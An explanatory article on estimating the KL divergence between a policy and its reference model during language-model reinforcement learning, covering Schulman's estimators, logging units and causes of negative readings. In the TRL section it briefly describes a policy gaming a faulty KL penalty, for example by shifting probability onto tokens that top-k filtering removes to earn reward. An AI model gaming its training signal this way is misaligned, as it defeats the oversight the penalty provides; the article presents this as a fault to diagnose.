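# KL divergence from the reference model in language model reinforcement learning: estimators and training curves

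## What KL to the reference measures and why it is estimated

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It generates text by drawing a token from those probabilities, appending it, and repeating until it draws an end token. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of existing text. Many then train it further with reinforcement learning, using scores for the text it generates.

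In each round of reinforcement learning, the model writes one or more responses to each prompt in a batch, and every response gets a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between answers. In training on mathematics or code, it usually comes from a program that checks the result. An optimiser then changes the weights to make responses with better-than-expected scores more probable and the others less probable, and the updated model responds to the next batch. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, written π, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

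The score only approximates what the developers want. A policy can learn to produce text that a reward model rates highly but people do not, and it can lose fluency or skills that the score doesn't measure. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model, usually from the start of reinforcement learning, as the reference model, π_ref, and measure how far the policy has moved from it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) lists language drift, over-optimisation of the reward and forgetting as the reasons for staying near the reference. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) adds preserving diversity among the samples.

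Many recipes also use the measured KL divergence as a training penalty, with a coefficient β that sets its strength, while others only monitor it. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on training language models after pretraining, practitioners watch the curve because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Some teams reset the reference model during the run, and the curve then shows the drift since the last reset.

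### The definition, on three tokens

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For two distributions over the same outcomes y it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) × [log π(y) − log π_ref(y)],

with the sum running over all outcomes. In words: draw an outcome from π, take the log of how much more probable it is under π than under π_ref, and average over many draws. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat is a factor of e, about 2.72, in probability.

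Take a vocabulary of three tokens and a single draw.

| Token | π | π_ref | log π − log π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.470 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.457 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.20 | −2.996 |

Weighting the last column by π gives 0.376 − 0.087 − 0.030 = 0.259 nats. The total is positive even though two of the three entries are negative, because KL is always positive when the two distributions differ. This follows from the fact that log x is at most x − 1 for every positive x. Setting x = π_ref/π and averaging under π shows that the average of π_ref/π − 1 is an upper bound on the average of log(π_ref/π). That bound is zero because the reference probabilities sum to one. KL is the negative of the average of log(π_ref/π), so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only when the distributions are identical.

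Swapping the two distributions changes the KL, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In the same table, KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over draws from the reference, is 0.501 nats, almost double the 0.259 nats of KL(π‖π_ref). The gap widens as the policy puts less probability on token C. If C's probability under π falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 and B gets the difference, KL(π‖π_ref) rises only to 0.294, while KL(π_ref‖π) rises to 1.407. At a probability of exactly zero, KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.295 and KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite.

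KL(π‖π_ref), the KL to the reference, is large when the policy produces text that the reference would hardly ever produce, but grows slowly as the policy drops text that the reference used to produce. If the policy keeps only a fraction p of the reference's probability mass, in unchanged proportions, the KL to the reference is −log p, so a policy that has lost 99% of that mass has a KL of 4.6 nats. The KL in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π), is large when the policy no longer covers text that the reference produces, and increases much less when the policy adds text that the reference would not have written.

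The names "forward" and "reverse" are not used consistently for the two directions of KL. Most researchers who train language models call KL(π‖π_ref) "reverse" and KL(π_ref‖π) "forward", as do Lambert and *A Comedy of Estimators*, but Tang and Munos use "reverse" for KL(π_ref‖π). *A Comedy of Estimators* and Tang and Munos both report that when the KL estimate serves as a loss in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt), a popular implementation minimises KL(π_ref‖π). The first calls this the forward KL and the second calls it the reverse KL. The reliable way to identify the direction is to check which model generated the text used to compute the average.

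### Whole responses, and why nobody can sum over them

In training, the outcomes are entire responses. A response's probability is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for a response is a sum over its positions. Averaging this sum one position at a time over responses sampled from the policy π gives the chain rule, by which the KL between the two distributions over responses equals the expected sum of the KLs between the models' next-token distributions at each position of a response sampled from π.

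Because the KL is averaged over text sampled from π, a disagreement between the two models at some point in a text is weighted by how often the policy reaches that point. For example, if both models open an answer with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time, agree on everything after "Yes", and differ by 1 nat over the text after "No", the KL to the reference is 0.1 nats. If training then lowers the policy's probability of "No" to 0.1%, the disagreement after "No" contributes only 0.001 nats, but the new disagreement about the opening word adds just under 0.1. The total is still 0.10 nats, even though the policy now almost never answers "No".

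Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response. Even a three-token vocabulary allows about 5 × 10^47 responses of 100 tokens. In general, Tang and Munos count V^T_max possible responses for a vocabulary of V tokens and a maximum length T_max, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of 1,000 give 10^5000. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) sets no limit on length, which makes the number of possible responses infinite. Shortcuts exist for some simple families, such as pairs of Gaussian distributions and certain finite-state machines, but Amini and colleagues see no reason to expect one for neural language models.

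Researchers who want an exact KL to test estimators against use small problems. Tang and Munos use a choice among 100 outcomes. The toy model in *A Comedy of Estimators* generates sequences of zeros and ones in which the chance of a one depends only on how many ones came before. On a real model, it is still feasible to sum over the vocabulary at one position, but not to enumerate all the texts that might lead up to it.

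### The measurement loop

KL to the reference can be estimated from samples because it is an average over text from the policy, which reinforcement learning already generates. Lambert gives the procedure in a few lines of code. The policy generates responses, and both models then run over the same tokens. The program takes the log-probability each model assigned to each generated token, sums these along each response, and subtracts the reference's total from the policy's. The mean over all responses and prompts in the batch is the KL estimate.

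In the three-token example, with the same probabilities at every position, the loop gives 3 × 0.470 − 0.457 = 0.953 for the response AABA, while the true value for four tokens is 1.037. For the response BAB it gives −0.444, while the true value is 0.778. The estimate from a single response can therefore be far from the true value, and even negative. The average over independent responses is correct in expectation, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of responses. In *Approximating KL Divergence*, Schulman (2020) starts from this sample average and looks for formulas with less noise.

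The guarantee holds only on-policy, when the tokens are sampled from the same distribution used to compute their probabilities. Training code often departs from this slightly. In standard GRPO, the policy generates text at the start of each step, and its weights may then change several times before the next batch. NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*, the guide to its open training library, describes a reweighting that corrects the KL term for this mismatch. The library leaves the correction off by default to match standard GRPO.

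Another departure arises when teams sample only from the most probable tokens (top-k or top-p filtering), as many do. In that case, NeMo RL computes the KL from the unfiltered probabilities of both policy and reference so that they are comparable, but the text still comes from the filtered distribution.

### Nats per token and nats per response

The loop as described estimates a per-sequence KL, summed over a whole response. Many programs divide by length and log a per-token KL, and the two can move in opposite directions. For example, if responses grow from 100 to 4,000 tokens during a run while the per-token KL falls from 0.02 to 0.002 nats, the per-sequence KL rises from 2 nats to 8.

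Both numbers are right. The per-token figure shows that the policy's typical next-token choice has moved closer to the reference's. The per-sequence figure shows that a typical response is now about 3,000 (e^8) times more probable under the policy than under the reference, up from about 7 times. The per-sequence figure is the KL in the textbook objective, which is reward minus β times the divergence between distributions over responses. But it grows with response length even when the per-token KL stays the same, so it is a poor way to compare runs with short and long answers. A KL value is nearly impossible to interpret without its unit and the response length.

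Lengths now vary widely. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a survey of open-source training libraries, mentions contexts of up to 200,000 tokens in the training of MiniMax-M2.5. If the model generated only a tenth of those 200,000 tokens, a KL of 0.002 nats per token would add up to 40 nats.

Even "per token" is ambiguous when a batch mixes lengths. NVIDIA gives the example of a batch with one 10-token and one 1,000-token response. Averaging over all 1,010 tokens gives the long response about 99% of the weight, while averaging within each response first gives each response half. If the short response has a KL of 0.1 nats per token and the long one 0.001, the first method gives 0.002 and the second gives 0.05, although the per-sequence KL is 1 nat for both responses. In NeMo RL, one setting switches between the two averages, which changes the scale of the logged `kl_penalty`, the metric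 for drift from the reference. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for an implementation of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO modifies), describes a penalty that sums over the response instead, so the same β penalizes drift with very different strength in the two libraries.

### Three quantities that logs call KL

Besides the KL to the reference, two other quantities regularly appear under the same label.

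One KL divergence compares the current policy with the policy just before the latest update. It measures the size of a step, and algorithms in the PPO family try to keep it small. Hugging Face logs it as `policy/approxkl_avg` and warns that it is not the same as `objective/kl`, which measures drift from the reference. The term "KL penalty" can also refer to either divergence. PyTorch's *KLPENPPOLoss* has a KL penalty with a coefficient called beta, which is adjusted to keep the KL near a default target of 0.01, but the reference model is not involved. The policy can still drift far from the reference when each step is small, because a thousand updates may all move it slightly in the same direction.

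The other KL compares the engine that generates the text with the engine that trains on it. Most large set-ups use separate software for the two jobs, for speed. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) explains that identical weights yield slightly different token probabilities because the engines differ in their kernels, batch shapes and division of work across chips, and the order of operations affects the result in floating-point arithmetic. NeMo RL logs the gap in each direction, as `gen_kl_error` and `policy_kl_error`. Swift, another training framework, lists the same gap on its *training inference mismatch* page as `kl`, under the prefix `rollout_correction/`.

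Size does not distinguish the KL to the reference from the mismatch between engines. NVIDIA puts the typical mismatch at about 0.001 nats per token, the same order of magnitude as the 0.002 of drift in the long-response example above. The two are easier to tell apart at the start of the curve. The policy and the reference normally have the same weights at the first step, so the KL to the reference starts at zero, whereas the engine mismatch is present from the first batch.

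Some training logs don't include KL to the reference. In Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the metric `kl` is KL to the reference, but the program logs it only if β is nonzero, and the default is zero. Lambert reports that developers have often dropped the penalty towards the reference in recent recipes for models that use tools over many turns, because the failures they now try to prevent come from drift between the sampler and the trainer. A "KL" in the log of such a run is more likely to measure that drift than drift from the reference.

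## Schulman's comparison of the three estimators

Programs that log any of these divergences often compute it with one of three short formulas from Schulman's note of March 2020. The note began as an explanation of a trick in Schulman's code, which averaged ½(log π − log π_ref)² over samples instead of log π − log π_ref, the term in the definition of KL.

The three formulas are for cases where a program cannot sum over all outcomes, or where the programmer prefers simpler code that stores one log-probability per sample instead of the whole distribution. Schulman considers the simpler code reasonable when KL is only a diagnostic. For each sample, all three formulas need only the ratio r = π_ref/π of the outcome's probabilities under the reference model and the policy.

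### k1 and k2

The naive estimator, k1 = −log r, follows directly from the definition of KL and equals log π − log π_ref for one sample. It is unbiased, so its average over infinitely many samples equals the true KL. Its weakness is its variance, which measures how much the estimate scatters from one sample to the next. Averaging n independent samples divides the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) by √n.

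Schulman says k1 has high variance because it is "negative for half of the samples" even though KL is never negative. Zhang (2025), in *Re-understanding KL Approximation from an RL-for-LLM Lens*, objects that an average can be nonnegative even if some of its terms are negative, and attributes the variance to extreme values combined with cancellation between positive and negative terms.

A series expansion shows where the noise comes from when the two distributions are close. Write r = 1 + u, so that u is the relative difference between the two probabilities. The average of r under π is 1, so u averages to zero. Then

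k1 = −log(1 + u) = −u + u²/2 − u³/3 + …

The term −u averages to zero, but it adds noise to every sample. The KL comes almost entirely from u²/2. If u is typically around 0.1, each sample has noise of about 0.1 and a signal of about 0.005. This noise often makes individual samples negative, and it occurs even without extreme values.

The squared estimator, k2 = ½(log r)², removes the noisy term from each sample. Its expansion is

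k2 = u²/2 − u³/2 + …

The leading term is the one that gives the KL, so the averages of k1 and k2 differ only from the third order on.

Schulman reaches the same conclusion through f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average of f(r) under π for some convex function f. Taking f(x) = −log x gives KL, and f(x) = ½(log x)² gives the average of k2. When two distributions from the same family differ by a small parameter change θ, every f-divergence with a smooth f is approximately ½f″(1) × θᵀFθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the probabilities respond to each parameter. Both functions have f″(1) = 1, so KL and the average of k2 are approximately equal for small changes. Strictly, ½(log x)² is not convex above x = e, so the average of k2 is not a true f-divergence when some ratios exceed e, but the argument still holds because it uses only the behaviour of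 f near x = 1.

Schulman's comparison does not cover distributions that are far apart. In the earlier three-token example, where the true KL is 0.259 nats, k2 averages 0.153 nats, which is 41% too low. Taking more samples would not correct this error.

### k3

Schulman uses a control variate to get an unbiased estimator with low variance. A control variate is a quantity whose true average is known and whose random fluctuations are correlated with the estimate's. If its average over a batch is above the true average, the batch is unrepresentative in a known direction, and the estimate can be adjusted to compensate.

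The candidate here is r − 1, which has mean zero under π whenever π gives some probability to everything the reference can produce. The expression

−log r + λ(r − 1)

is therefore an unbiased estimator of KL for any fixed λ. When r is large, r − 1 is high and −log r is low, so the two fluctuations partly cancel. Amini and colleagues give the variance of the sum as

Var(k1) + λ² Var(r − 1) + 2λ Cov(k1, r − 1),

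and prove that the covariance is minus the sum of the two KLs, KL(π‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π). It is negative whenever the distributions differ, so a small enough positive λ always helps. The best λ is the sum of the two KLs divided by the variance of r. Nobody can readily compute that for language models, since it depends on the very quantities one is trying to estimate.

Schulman chooses λ = 1 for a simpler reason. By the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, which also proves that KL cannot be negative,

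k3 = (r − 1) − log r

is never negative, and it is zero only when the two probabilities are equal. It measures the vertical gap between the logarithm and its tangent at x = 1, which makes it an example of a Bregman divergence. In the expansion, adding r − 1 = u cancels the −u in k1 exactly and leaves u²/2 − u³/3 + …, so the average is unchanged and the first-order noise is gone.

| r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
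|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| 0.9 | +0.105 | 0.0056 | 0.0054 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −0.095 | 0.0045 | 0.0047 |
| 2.0 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |

For ratios within 10% of 1, k1 is at least about twenty times larger in magnitude than k2 or k3, and its sign depends on whether the ratio is above or below 1.

The tangent construction also works for the opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π). Schulman's estimator for it, r log r − (r − 1), uses samples from π and is never negative.

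### The Gaussian tests

Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions, where the exact KL is known, using ten million samples for each test. Both distributions had a standard deviation of 1. Their means were 0.1 apart in one test, for a KL of 0.005 nats, and 1 apart in the other, for a KL of 0.5 nats. The bias and standard deviation below are for a single sample, as fractions of the true KL. The last column is the number of samples at which the standard deviation of the average falls to 10% of the true KL. For a standard deviation of 20, that is (20/0.1)² = 40,000.

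| True KL | Estimator | Bias | Standard deviation | Samples for 10% scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | k1 | 0 | 20 | 40,000 |
| 0.005 | k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 200 |
| 0.005 | k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 200 |
| 0.5 | k1 | 0 | 2 | 400 |
| 0.5 | k2 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 300 |
| 0.5 | k3 | 0 | 1.7 | 290 |

At the larger KL, averaging k2 over 300 samples reduces the scatter to 10% of the true KL, but the averages center on 0.625 instead of 0.5. Since k3 had no bias and slightly less scatter than k2, Schulman concluded that it "appears to be a strictly better estimator".

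For normal distributions like these, the bias and variance of each estimator can be calculated exactly as functions of the KL. The relative standard deviation of k1 is √(2/KL) for a single sample, so reducing it to 10% takes 200/KL samples. That is 100,000 samples at 0.002 nats, the per-token drift in the earlier long-response example. The relative bias of k2 is half the KL in nats. With k3, about 200 samples are enough to reach 10%, however small the KL gets.

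The advantage of k3 over k1 shrinks as the KL grows, because k3 sets λ = 1, which is nearly ideal only for close distributions. k1 has 200 times the variance of k3 at a KL of 0.005 but only 1.4 times at 0.5, and above about 0.63 nats k3 is the noisier of the two. The best λ is 0.995 at a KL of 0.005 and 0.58 at 0.5, where using it would reduce the number of samples needed from 290 to about 170.

Drift is also spread less evenly over language model tokens than over draws from two overlapping normal distributions, because at many positions the next token is almost forced and both models agree. Suppose that the policy and the reference are identical at nine positions in ten and that the other tenth hold all the drift, with the average still at 0.005 nats per token. If the log-ratios at those positions are normally distributed, as in the tests, k1 still needs about 40,000 tokens for 10% scatter,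 while k3 needs about 3,000 instead of 200. The advantage of k3 is still large, but much smaller than in the table.

### Negative averages by chance

An average of k1 values can be negative, but an average of k2 or k3 values cannot. In the test at a KL of 0.005, a single k1 value has a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so it is negative 48% of the time. Averaging 100 samples reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, and the average is negative about 31% of the time. This falls to 16% with 400 samples and about 2% with 1,600. At a KL of 0.5, only 16 samples are needed to reach 2%.

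Negative k1 estimates are normal in small batches and near the start of a run, when the policy is still close to the reference model. They should become rare as the number of tokens grows, unlike negative estimates caused by sampling text from the wrong distribution.

Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters*, a guide for users of the company's training service, describes using two estimators credited to Schulman's note to log the KL between the policy that generated the data and the policy being updated. According to the guide, training has been stable with this KL below 0.01. By the Gaussian formula, k1 needs about 20,000 tokens, or 100 responses of 200 tokens each, to measure a KL of 0.01 to within 10%. On a much smaller batch, noise alone could push a k1 estimate across the 0.01 threshold.

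### A check on 100 options

Tang and Munos ran a similar comparison on discrete distributions. They made a reference distribution over 100 options by drawing 100 random scores from a standard normal distribution and converting them to probabilities. To get the policy, they added a second set of random scores to the first. For each sample size, they averaged that many samples, squared the difference from the exact KL, and took the mean over 100 repetitions.

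With few samples, k2 and k3 had smaller errors than k1. As the number of samples grew, k2's error levelled off because k2 is biased, and it ended up larger than k1's. Overall, k3 had a smaller error than k1.

Their set-up is close to Schulman's test at a KL of 0.5. If the number of options were very large, log r for samples from the policy would have exactly the same distribution as in that test. The bias of k2 would then be 0.125 nats, a quarter of the true KL, and k1 would match its accuracy at 16 samples. Beyond about 50 samples, most of the squared error of k2 would be bias, and its typical error would level off at 0.125 nats. With only 100 options, individual random draws will scatter around these figures.

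### Per token, then summed

Schulman's comparison leaves open whether one outcome in a language model is a token or a whole response. The choice doesn't affect k1, because a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. For k3, summing over tokens gives a different estimator from using the whole response's log-ratio.

Training code normally works per token. The function *k3_kl_token_estimate* in PyTorch's reinforcement learning library returns one k3 value for each token, and the calling program masks out irrelevant positions and sums or averages the rest. The sum is still an unbiased estimate of the KL between responses. Given the text so far, the ratio r for the next token averages exactly 1, so the added r − 1 has mean zero at every position, and by the chain rule the expected sum of the token KLs is the KL between responses.

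The alternative is to multiply the token ratios together and apply k3 once to the product. This is also unbiased, but the spread of the product grows very quickly with the number of tokens. The table gives the standard deviation, in nats, of the estimate from one response, assuming each token behaves like an independent draw in Schulman's small-KL test.

| Tokens | True KL | k1 | k3 per token, summed | k3 on the whole response |
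|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 3.2 | 0.22 | 148 |

At 1,000 tokens, the scatter is less than 5% of the true value for the per-token sum and thirty times the true value for the whole-response version. The crossing point with k1 is at about 126 tokens. The per-token column understates the scatter for real text, because responses differ in how many positions the two models disagree on, and summing over tokens does not remove that variation.

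*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same problem for a different ratio, the one that corrects for samples from an older version of the policy. The ratio for a full response is a product of per-token ratios, and it is unbiased but has high variance. Stopping the product at the current token avoids the variance from later tokens, and the benefit grows exponentially with the number of tokens left.

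Measurements on a real model agree, with k3 more than ten times noisier than k1 when the ratio is applied to whole responses. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and estimated its KL to the model before that training, with 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. At one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 nats for k1 and 2.54 for k3, for a KL of 6.76. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, repeated the experiment with a policy they trained the same way and found 3.32 for k1 and 35.67 for k3, for a KL of 6.69. The two papers' figures for k1 differ by a factor of about 21, close to √512, so the earlier figures are probably for an average over all 512 prompts and the later ones for a single prompt.

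Re and colleagues fitted λ to the samples, which reduced the estimator's standard deviation from 35.67 to 11.44, still more than three times that of k1. Setting λ = 0 gives k1, so the ideal λ would give a standard deviation no higher than k1's, and the fitted value must have been far from ideal. Fitting λ requires an estimate of the variance of r, and over whole responses that variance depends on rare samples with very large ratios.

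## Negative KL readings in PPO training libraries

An average of k1 values over a small batch is often negative by chance. If the average stays negative over large batches, the text did not come from the distribution whose probabilities the program is using. The older PPO trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, printed a warning when the estimated KL to the reference turned negative.

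In the forum thread *Unstable PPO training*, a user's log includes the trainer's warning that "KL divergence is starting to become negative", with a value of −5529.82, and that this "might be a precursor for failed training". The warning includes advice to check the generation settings or review the training hyperparameters. In the same run, the average ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities reached 2.4 × 10^15, far above the limit of 10 at which the trainer skips a batch. Lowering the learning rate only delayed the failure, and generation eventually stopped because the probabilities were no longer valid numbers. The weights had probably diverged, causing the negative KL. The user also tried to fix the problem by setting a minimum response length, which can itself make the KL reading negative.

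### The causes in TRL's documentation

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* recommends keeping the KL between 0 and 10. That must mean nats per response, because 10 nats per token would mean a probability ratio of about 22,000 at every token. The FAQ says things generally work if the program generates text "by purely sampling from the model distribution", and it gives two settings that break this condition.

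Top-k sampling is one cause of negative KL readings. The policy can spread its probability more evenly, which makes its k most probable tokens less probable than they are under the reference. The sampler still draws only from those k tokens.

The other is a forced minimum length, which makes the sampler ignore the end token until the response is long enough. The FAQ describes a policy that gives the end token a very low probability and all other tokens very high ones. The copy of the FAQ in the forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation* instead gives the end token the high probability and the other tokens low ones, and only that version produces a negative reading. Suppose the policy gives the end token a probability of 0.9, the reference gives it 0.1, and the other tokens keep their proportions. Every token the sampler is forced to draw then contributes log(0.1/0.9) = −2.2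 nats, and 20 of them add up to −44.

The copy in the thread also includes padding. When a program generates several responses together, it adds padding tokens to the shorter ones until the longest is finished. A policy can learn to give padding a very low probability, which lowers the KL unless the program leaves those positions out.

A negative reading turns the KL penalty on the reward into a bonus. In the minimum-length example, the bonus is 2.2 at β = 0.05, the default in TRL's PPO trainer. Hugging Face warns that exploiting such a fault may be much easier for a policy than learning the task. The recommended settings switch off top-k, top-p and the minimum length.

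### Why the average goes negative

Let μ be the distribution that the tokens actually come from. Adding and subtracting log μ inside the average of k1 gives

average of k1 under μ = KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π).

Both terms on the right are at least zero. When μ equals π, the second term is zero and the reading is the true KL. Otherwise, the reading is negative whenever μ is closer to the reference than to the policy. A larger batch reduces the noise in the reading but does not remove this error.

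This example is calculated from the definitions, not measured on a language model. It has three tokens, with π = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and π_ref = (0.6, 0.35, 0.05). The true KL to the reference is 0.140 nats, mostly from the third token, which is four times as likely under the policy as under the reference. If the sampler keeps only the top two tokens, it draws from the rescaled distribution μ = (0.625, 0.375, 0). KL(μ‖π_ref) is then 0.051 and KL(μ‖π) is 0.223, so k1 averages 0.051 − 0.223 = −0.172.

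| Policy and sampling | True KL | k1 | k3 | k3 − k1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π, no filter | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0 |
| π, temperature 0.7 | 0.140 | 0.067 | 0.112 | 0.044 |
| π, top two tokens | 0.140 | −0.172 | 0.016 | 0.188 |
| π and π_ref swapped, top two tokens | 0.094 | 0.172 | 0.014 | −0.158 |

In the second row, the program samples at a temperature below 1, which favours probable tokens, but computes log-probabilities without the temperature. The reading stays positive but is half the true value. TRL's PPO trainer samples at 0.7 by default, so both models' log-probabilities must be computed at that temperature too.

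For a filter, the identity simplifies. Let m and m_ref be the total probability that the policy and the reference give to the tokens that survive. The average of k1 is then log(m/m_ref) plus the KL between the two models after both are rescaled to those tokens. In the example with the top two tokens, the first term is log(0.8/0.95) = −0.172 and the second is 0.0001. Filtering therefore makes the reading too low when the policy has become less certain than the reference, and too high when it has become more certain, as in the last row.

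The same formula shows how a policy could exploit top-k sampling. If it moves half its probability to tokens that the filter always removes and keeps the others in proportion, the generated text does not change, but each token's k1 falls by 0.69. Over 32 tokens, the response limit in the recommended settings, the total falls by 22 nats, which adds 1.1 units of reward at β = 0.05. Top-p sampling limits this effect because it keeps at least a fraction p of the policy's probability at every position. With p = 0.95, the average k1 can't fall below −0.051 nats per token, though even that is large next to a typical drift of 0.002.

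### What k3 hides, and a check on the sampling

In the current version of Hugging Face's TRL, users of the PPO trainer can compute `objective/kl` with either k1, the default, or k3. The GRPO trainer uses k3, so its `kl` metric cannot go negative, no matter how wrong the sampling is.

In the top-two example, k3 averages 0.016 nats, which looks like a small, healthy drift, but the true value is nearly nine times larger. Switching from k1 to k3 removes the negative readings but not the fault that causes them.

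Logging both estimators avoids this. For any batch, k3 − k1 is the average of r − 1, the term Schulman added because its mean is zero under correct sampling. In the top-two example the difference is 0.188. With correct sampling and 1,000 tokens, it would typically differ from zero by only 0.012. This check is an inference from the formulas, not a published diagnostic. It adds almost no computation, since both estimators use the same two log-probabilities.

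Under correct sampling, the expected value of r is never above 1, so batches that repeatedly average more than 1 suggest that the sampling is wrong. Averages repeatedly below 1 are harder to interpret, because they also occur when the policy has almost stopped producing text that the reference would write, and batches then rarely contain the tokens with very large r.

### The Stable-Baselines3 request

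In May 2021, a user asked the maintainers of Stable-Baselines3, an open-source collection of general reinforcement learning algorithms, to replace the KL estimate in its PPO (the request is reproduced in Lightrun's *Better KL Divergence Approximation*). The library averaged log π_old − log π_new over the batch, which is the k1 estimate of how far an update moved the policy, and stopped updating when the result exceeded 1.5 times a target. The user objected that negative values could make this check fail and proposed Schulman's non-negative estimator instead. The maintainers closed the request, and the library now uses that estimator.

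Switching to k3 was the right fix here. The samples come from the old policy, so k1 is correct on average and its negative values are only noise. That noise was large enough to matter. With a target of 0.01, a true KL of 0.02 and 64 samples, the Gaussian formula gives a k1 estimate below the limit of 0.015 about 42% of the time and below zero 21% of the time. TRL's negative readings came from a biased average, which k3 does not fix.

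### Reused samples, masks and padding

TRL's PPO trainer makes four passes over each batch by default, and from the second pass on, the text comes from an older policy than the one being trained. If the program recomputes the KL to the reference with the new weights, the identity applies with μ = π_old. On the first batch of a run, π_old is the reference, so the average of k1 is exactly −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative however the update changed the policy.

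For a small update, k3 is more accurate than k1 on these reused samples. The average of r − 1 is then about twice the KL, so if the true KL is 0.005, k1 averages about −0.005 and k3 about +0.005. Later in a run, the policy has normally drifted further from the reference than one update moves it, so the average of k1 stays positive. A program can avoid the problem by computing the KL once, before the first update, or reduce it by weighting each token by π/π_old, as NVIDIA's correction does.

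Mistakes in masking (marking which positions count) can also produce negative KL readings, even when the sampler is unchanged. A 10-token answer padded to 53 tokens, the default response length in TRL's PPO trainer, has 43 padding positions. If the policy's log-probability for each padding token is 1 nat below the reference's and the code doesn't mask these positions, they lower the summed KL estimate by 43 nats.

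Masking too many tokens also causes errors. Many models have no padding token, and the recommended settings use the end token for padding. Code that identifies padding by that token also masks the real end token of each response. Suppose the policy ends the response at some position with probability 0.5 and the reference with 0.2, and the other tokens have the same relative probabilities under both models. The true KL at that position is 0.223 nats, but without the end token the result is −0.235. A policy that learns to write shorter answers would produce such readings regularly. The k3 − k1 check also detects this error, with a difference of 0.3 at that position.

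*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) identifies retokenization as another fault. If a system converts the generated tokens to text and back, it may get a different token sequence, so the trainer scores tokens that the model never sampled. Passing the token IDs directly to the trainer prevents this.

### When a separate engine generates the text

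When an inference engine such as vLLM generates the text and a separate trainer computes the gradients, the engine's sampling distribution μ never exactly matches the trainer's policy π. The gap is typically about 0.001 nats per token.

This gap usually has little effect on the KL to the reference. If the trainer computes the log-probabilities of both policy and reference, the gap enters both terms of the identity and mostly cancels, so the KL estimate on the first batch is still zero. If the trainer computes the policy's log-probabilities but the sampling engine computes the reference's, the first estimate is always about −0.001 nats per token, or −4 nats over a response of 4,000 tokens.

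The engine may also report log-probabilities from a different distribution than the one it sampled from. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that their version of vLLM could not directly return the adjusted probabilities used for sampling, so they patched it. If the sampler reports unadjusted values, even the estimated KL between the engines can be negative.

The more serious damage is to the policy update, which uses the trainer's probabilities for tokens sampled from a different distribution. On Qwen2.5-32B, Yao and colleagues found some tokens that vLLM gave a probability of 1 and the trainer gave 0. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) described four GRPO runs in which Qwen3-14B-Base used tools over several turns. All four improved for a while and then collapsed as their gradients exploded, and the standard fixes did not help.

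### KL spikes and collapse

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tracked the KL between sampler and trainer in three runs that trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5-VL model on Bigmath, a set of mathematics problems. Responses could be up to 4,096 tokens long. Without correction for the difference between sampler and trainer, the reward collapsed partway through training, and the KL spiked at about the same time, around step 318. With importance weighting, which multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's, the KL stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes, and training continued. In the third run, the sampler and trainer agreed to the last bit, so the KL was zero throughout, and training was also smooth.

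The uncorrected run doesn't show whether the KL spike or the collapse came first. The other two runs suggest that the gap helped cause the collapse, and a later experiment tested this more directly. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduced VeXact, an inference engine that matches its trainer exactly, and compared it with vLLM in otherwise identical runs. Both runs trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. After step 280, the vLLM run's training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run reached 0.753 in training and 0.534 on AIME 2024.

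The KL curve did not always rise when reward fell. In GRPO runs on Qwen3-1.7B, the vLLM run's reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, while k1 and k3 stayed nearly flat for the first 700. Both estimators used the trainer's probabilities for the old and updated policies, not the sampler's. When the old policy's probabilities came from vLLM instead, both estimators rose noticeably as the reward fell.

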